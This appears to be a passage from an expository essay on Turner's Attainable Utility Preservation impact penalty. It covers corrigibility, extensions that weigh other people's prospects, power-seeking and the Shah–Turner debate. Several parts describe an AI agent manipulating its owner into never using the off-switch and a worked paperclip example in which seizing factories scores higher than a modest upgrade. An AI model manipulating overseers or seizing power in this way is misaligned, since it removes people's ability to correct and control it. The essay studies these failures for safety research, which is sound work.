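AUP provides some of the correctability it relies on, because the penalty on gains can lead an agent to accept being switched off. Turner did not think AUP would do much against manipulation, except where manipulation is a way of gaining power. An agent could leave its off-switch intact and persuade its owner never to use it. In 2018 Turner considered schemes in which "doing nothing" means pressing a button that asks engineers to inspect the agent's plan, then waiting a month or two. If the engineers would reject the plan and shut the agent down, doing nothing leaves it with very little ability, so a plan that keeps it running has a large penalty.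 The penalty then reflects the engineers' judgment, but this depends on their understanding the plan. By 2021 Turner had not thought about these schemes for a while, and said that a sufficiently capable AUP agent should not be called corrigible.

The bound covers only people who can direct the robot. A reader pointed out to Turner that an agent can protect its own ability to earn money for many possible goals without leaving anyone else able to earn any. Turner agreed and said this was the motivation for corrigibility, because people keep their options if the agent keeps its own and lets them use it. This doesn't protect a neighbor whose vase the robot breaks, because the neighbor can't give the robot orders. In a June 2021 edit to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner expected the method to solve a significant part of the side-effect problem for agents less capable than humans, but only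 where one agent serves one principal (the person or organization it works for).

### Effects far from the agent

In the same edit, Turner conceded that distance matters. A robot that knocks over nearby objects changes what it can do next, so the damage affects its Q-values, but an effect on the other side of the world may not change them. Turner therefore expected AUP to have problems with agents that don't physically interact with their surroundings. For example, a purchasing program could cause a shortage in a town it never observes, and no auxiliary goal learned from its observations would reflect the shortage.

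Turner had earlier counted this locality as an advantage. Rearranging stars that the agent can never reach is an enormous physical change, but it doesn't affect the agent's abilities, so it has no penalty. That is right for the stars, because people can't reach them either, but not for the distant town, where people live.

### Measuring other people's prospects

A more direct response is to include other people in the calculation. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, did this, and contrasted their method with work, including AUP, that considers only the agent's own future abilities. When their agent finishes its task, its final reward includes an estimate of how well others can do from the state it leaves behind:

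α₁ × own reward + α₂ × γ × Σ P(V) × V(final state)

Each V is a value function that someone might have, giving the future reward that person can expect from a state. P(V) is the probability of V, and γ is the discount factor. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to other people's prospects. If α₂ is 0.5, a robot that is certain to lower the piano owner's value from 1 to 0.3 loses about 0.35 in reward, whether or not the robot can play the piano.

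In an example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, an agent takes a tool from a shared toolshed and carries it all shift, long after it has stopped needing it, which delays everyone else who needs the tool. Keeping the tool doesn't reduce the agent's own abilities, so AUP gives it no reason to return the tool, but it would have a reason if it counted the other workers' rewards. They also describe versions that consider only the worst-off agent, or that give no credit for leaving others better off than they were at the start.

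The designer doesn't have to know who the other people are or what actions they can take, but does have to supply the probabilities P(V). Using random value functions would avoid that work, but the designer would still have to choose which features of the world those functions depend on.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, kept the random rewards and changed the position from which the agent evaluates them. Their gridworlds are based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.01 per step, with no reward for sparing vats or rescuing people. It learns Q-values for random rewards from its own experience, then uses them to calculate a penalty for side effects and an "empathy" bonus based on imagining itself in the other's position.

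The researchers trained agents with and without each term. In one room, an empty vat stood on the way to the goal, and in another, the agent had to detour to reach a vat with a person inside.

| What the agent is rewarded for | Empty vat on the path: vats left intact | Person in a vat off the path: people rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 3.8% | 0% |
| Task and side-effect penalty | 99.5% | 0% |
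| Task and empathy bonus | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| All three | 99.2% | 99.8% |

AUP was not designed to make an agent rescue people, so the zero in the second row is not a failure by AUP's own standard. The table is useful because it separates the randomness of the goals from whose position they are applied to. Random rewards did nothing for the trapped person when the agent considered only itself, but they were enough for a rescue once it considered the person's position.

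However, the rooms made this unusually easy. An agent that steps into a vat is trapped until the episode ends, so it can learn from experience what it loses by being trapped, whereas a robot has no experience of being unable to play a favorite piano. The combination of penalty and bonus was also less clearly successful in a room where the agent could rescue someone without smashing an extra vat. The agent usually rescued the person with or without the penalty, but 56% of the vats survived without the penalty and 52% with it.

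Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, makes the vase owner's point that the futures AUP protects are "the agent's own options". Balogh instead grades actions by what happens to the recipient. In a small world where people ask for water, relieving someone's thirst scores 1, missing the deadline scores 0.2 and giving poisoned water scores 0. The agent looks ahead for the least harm it can guarantee, and a veto removes unacceptable actions when an acceptable one exists. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, doing the agent's own task causes no immediate harm but leaves too little time to help, so the veto allows only replacing the water.

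The protected agents caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. But people had written the harm grades by hand, and the designer who forgot the vase had no such list of harms. The guarantees also assume that the agent has a correct model of its actions' effects.

Balogh also proves that if a learner's objective and inputs do not depend on the recipient's outcome, changing which outcomes are labeled harmful does not change the behavior it learns. An AUP agent with purely random goals appears to fit this description, so it can't adapt to a particular owner. It may still protect that owner if its behavior is good under most labelings, as leaving the crate out of the corner was in Options.

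### From vases to power

On AXRP, Turner distinguished robots that break things from agents capable of taking control of the world. With the more capable agents, the greatest loss would come from the AI taking power from people, and broken vases would hardly matter. In a later comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he called power-seeking "the worst part of goal-directed agency".

Turner developed this view in a sequence of essays, *Reframing Impact*. The sequence's conceptual version of AUP rewards an agent for its task and penalizes it for changing its own power. An agent making paperclips could improve its production a little, but it should not copy itself or build many factories. Turner presented this as an idea, separate from any formula that might implement it.

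The idea gives a different answer to whose abilities AUP preserves. The agent still considers only itself, but if it gains no power, it can't use that power to take options away from people. The argument relies on Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, that badly specified goals tend to lead to catastrophe because pursuing them well involves seeking power. Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true and, if it is, the conceptual version an 85% chance of preventing catastrophe. This version does little for the vase owner, since breaking a vase barely changes the robot's power. Turner also accepted that the penalty would hold back a well-meaning agent that needed power to stop a dangerous one.

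### Penalizing the agent's ability to do its own task

Turner then proposed doing without auxiliary goals altogether. The agent would be penalized for changes in its ability to earn its primary reward, R:

R(s, a) − |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, no-op)|

Taken literally, this formula cancels the reward for ordinary work. If making a paperclip earns 1 and has no later effect, it also raises the Q-value by 1, so the reward after the penalty is 0. Turner's aim, as described on AXRP, was to penalize large gains in the agent's ability to pursue its main goal without penalizing it for making widgets. The comparison therefore has to leave out the immediate reward.

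This proposal avoids the complaint about arbitrary random goals, but Krakovna objected that the agent's reward is usually not the true human utility, or even a good approximation, and that if it were, nobody would need an impact measure. Rohin Shah explained in a comment that, on Turner's own account, an event has an impact on someone when it changes that person's ability to get what they want, so limiting the impact on people means limiting changes to their attainable utility. The proposal limits changes to the agent's attainable utility for a different goal, and Shah asked why that should protect people's attainable utility.

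Shah considered one possible answer, that both depend on how much power the agent has. If the penalty kept the agent's power low, people might be able to pursue their goals about as well as they could without the agent. Shah doubted that the primary-goal penalty would do this unless it was so strong that the agent did nothing.

Turner asked whether Shah was objecting to the specific formula or to the concept behind it. Shah thought that keeping the agent's power low would probably work, but did not understand what it would mean to optimize for a goal without becoming more able to optimize for it. Turner compared this to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines, which would still let the manager plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah replied that this was clear only because Turner had named the forbidden steps,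 and asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours or switch to better steel. Shah found curing cancer an even harder case, because it is unclear what research would not make an agent more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions and put off a full answer.

Before the sequence, Shah had raised a broader worry about AUP. He expected that a strong penalty would block most interesting plans, both useful and catastrophic, and that a penalty weak enough to allow the useful ones would also allow the catastrophic ones. SafeLife is some evidence that AUP agents can do useful work, but it contained no catastrophic plans, so it could not test whether a penalty that allows useful work would still block catastrophes.

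An invented example shows how the problem can arise with the primary-goal penalty. A machine makes one paperclip per step. At this step only, the agent can skip making a paperclip to either upgrade the machine to make two per step or seize enough factories to make a thousand. The penalty is λ times the change in the discounted number of paperclips the agent can make later. With a discount factor of 0.996, that number is 249 if it does nothing now, 498 after the upgrade and 249,000 after the takeover. The upgrade is worthwhile if λ is below about 0.996, and the takeover if λ is below about 0.999996, so any λ that permits the upgrade also permits the takeover, which scores far better.

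Turner had expected gradually lowering λ to be safe if catastrophes required, say, ten times as much power as reasonable plans did. In the example, even a gap of hundreds of times doesn't make this safe, because the reward grows with the agent's ability as fast as the penalty does. A penalty that grew faster than the reward could separate the two plans. With λ at 1, the agent rejects both and keeps making one paperclip per step, which may be all the designer wanted. Shah's worry is strongest when the agent can't do the task without gaining new abilities.

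### Turner's later doubts

By 2021, Turner was less hopeful about using AUP to control very capable agents, and he explained why to Filan on AXRP. Even if researchers found the right penalty, companies would have a competitive reason to weaken it, and one company that weakened it too far could cause a disaster. AUP also doesn't address inner alignment, the problem of making sure a trained system pursues the goal its designers trained it on. These doubts apply however a designer chooses the auxiliary goals, even if the designer chooses none.

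Turner had also come to doubt that maximizing an objective was the right way to think about aligned AI, arguing that the best outcome for nearly all objectives would be catastrophic. Turner thought there was probably no clean way to stop an agent from seeking power within that framework, though penalizing its ability to pursue its main goal might still work.

In a note later added to an early post about AUP, Turner goes further and calls it a misconception to treat a reward function as specifying a goal. On this view, reward changes a system during training, somewhat as a learning rate does, and the trained system need not try to obtain it. Subtracting a penalty from the reward therefore does not give an agent the goal of avoiding that penalty. The criticism applies whether the auxiliary reward is random or written by the vase's owner. It doesn't cast doubt on the measured behavior of the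 SafeLife agents, but it means a designer can't predict what a trained agent will do just by working out which actions score best under the AUP formula.
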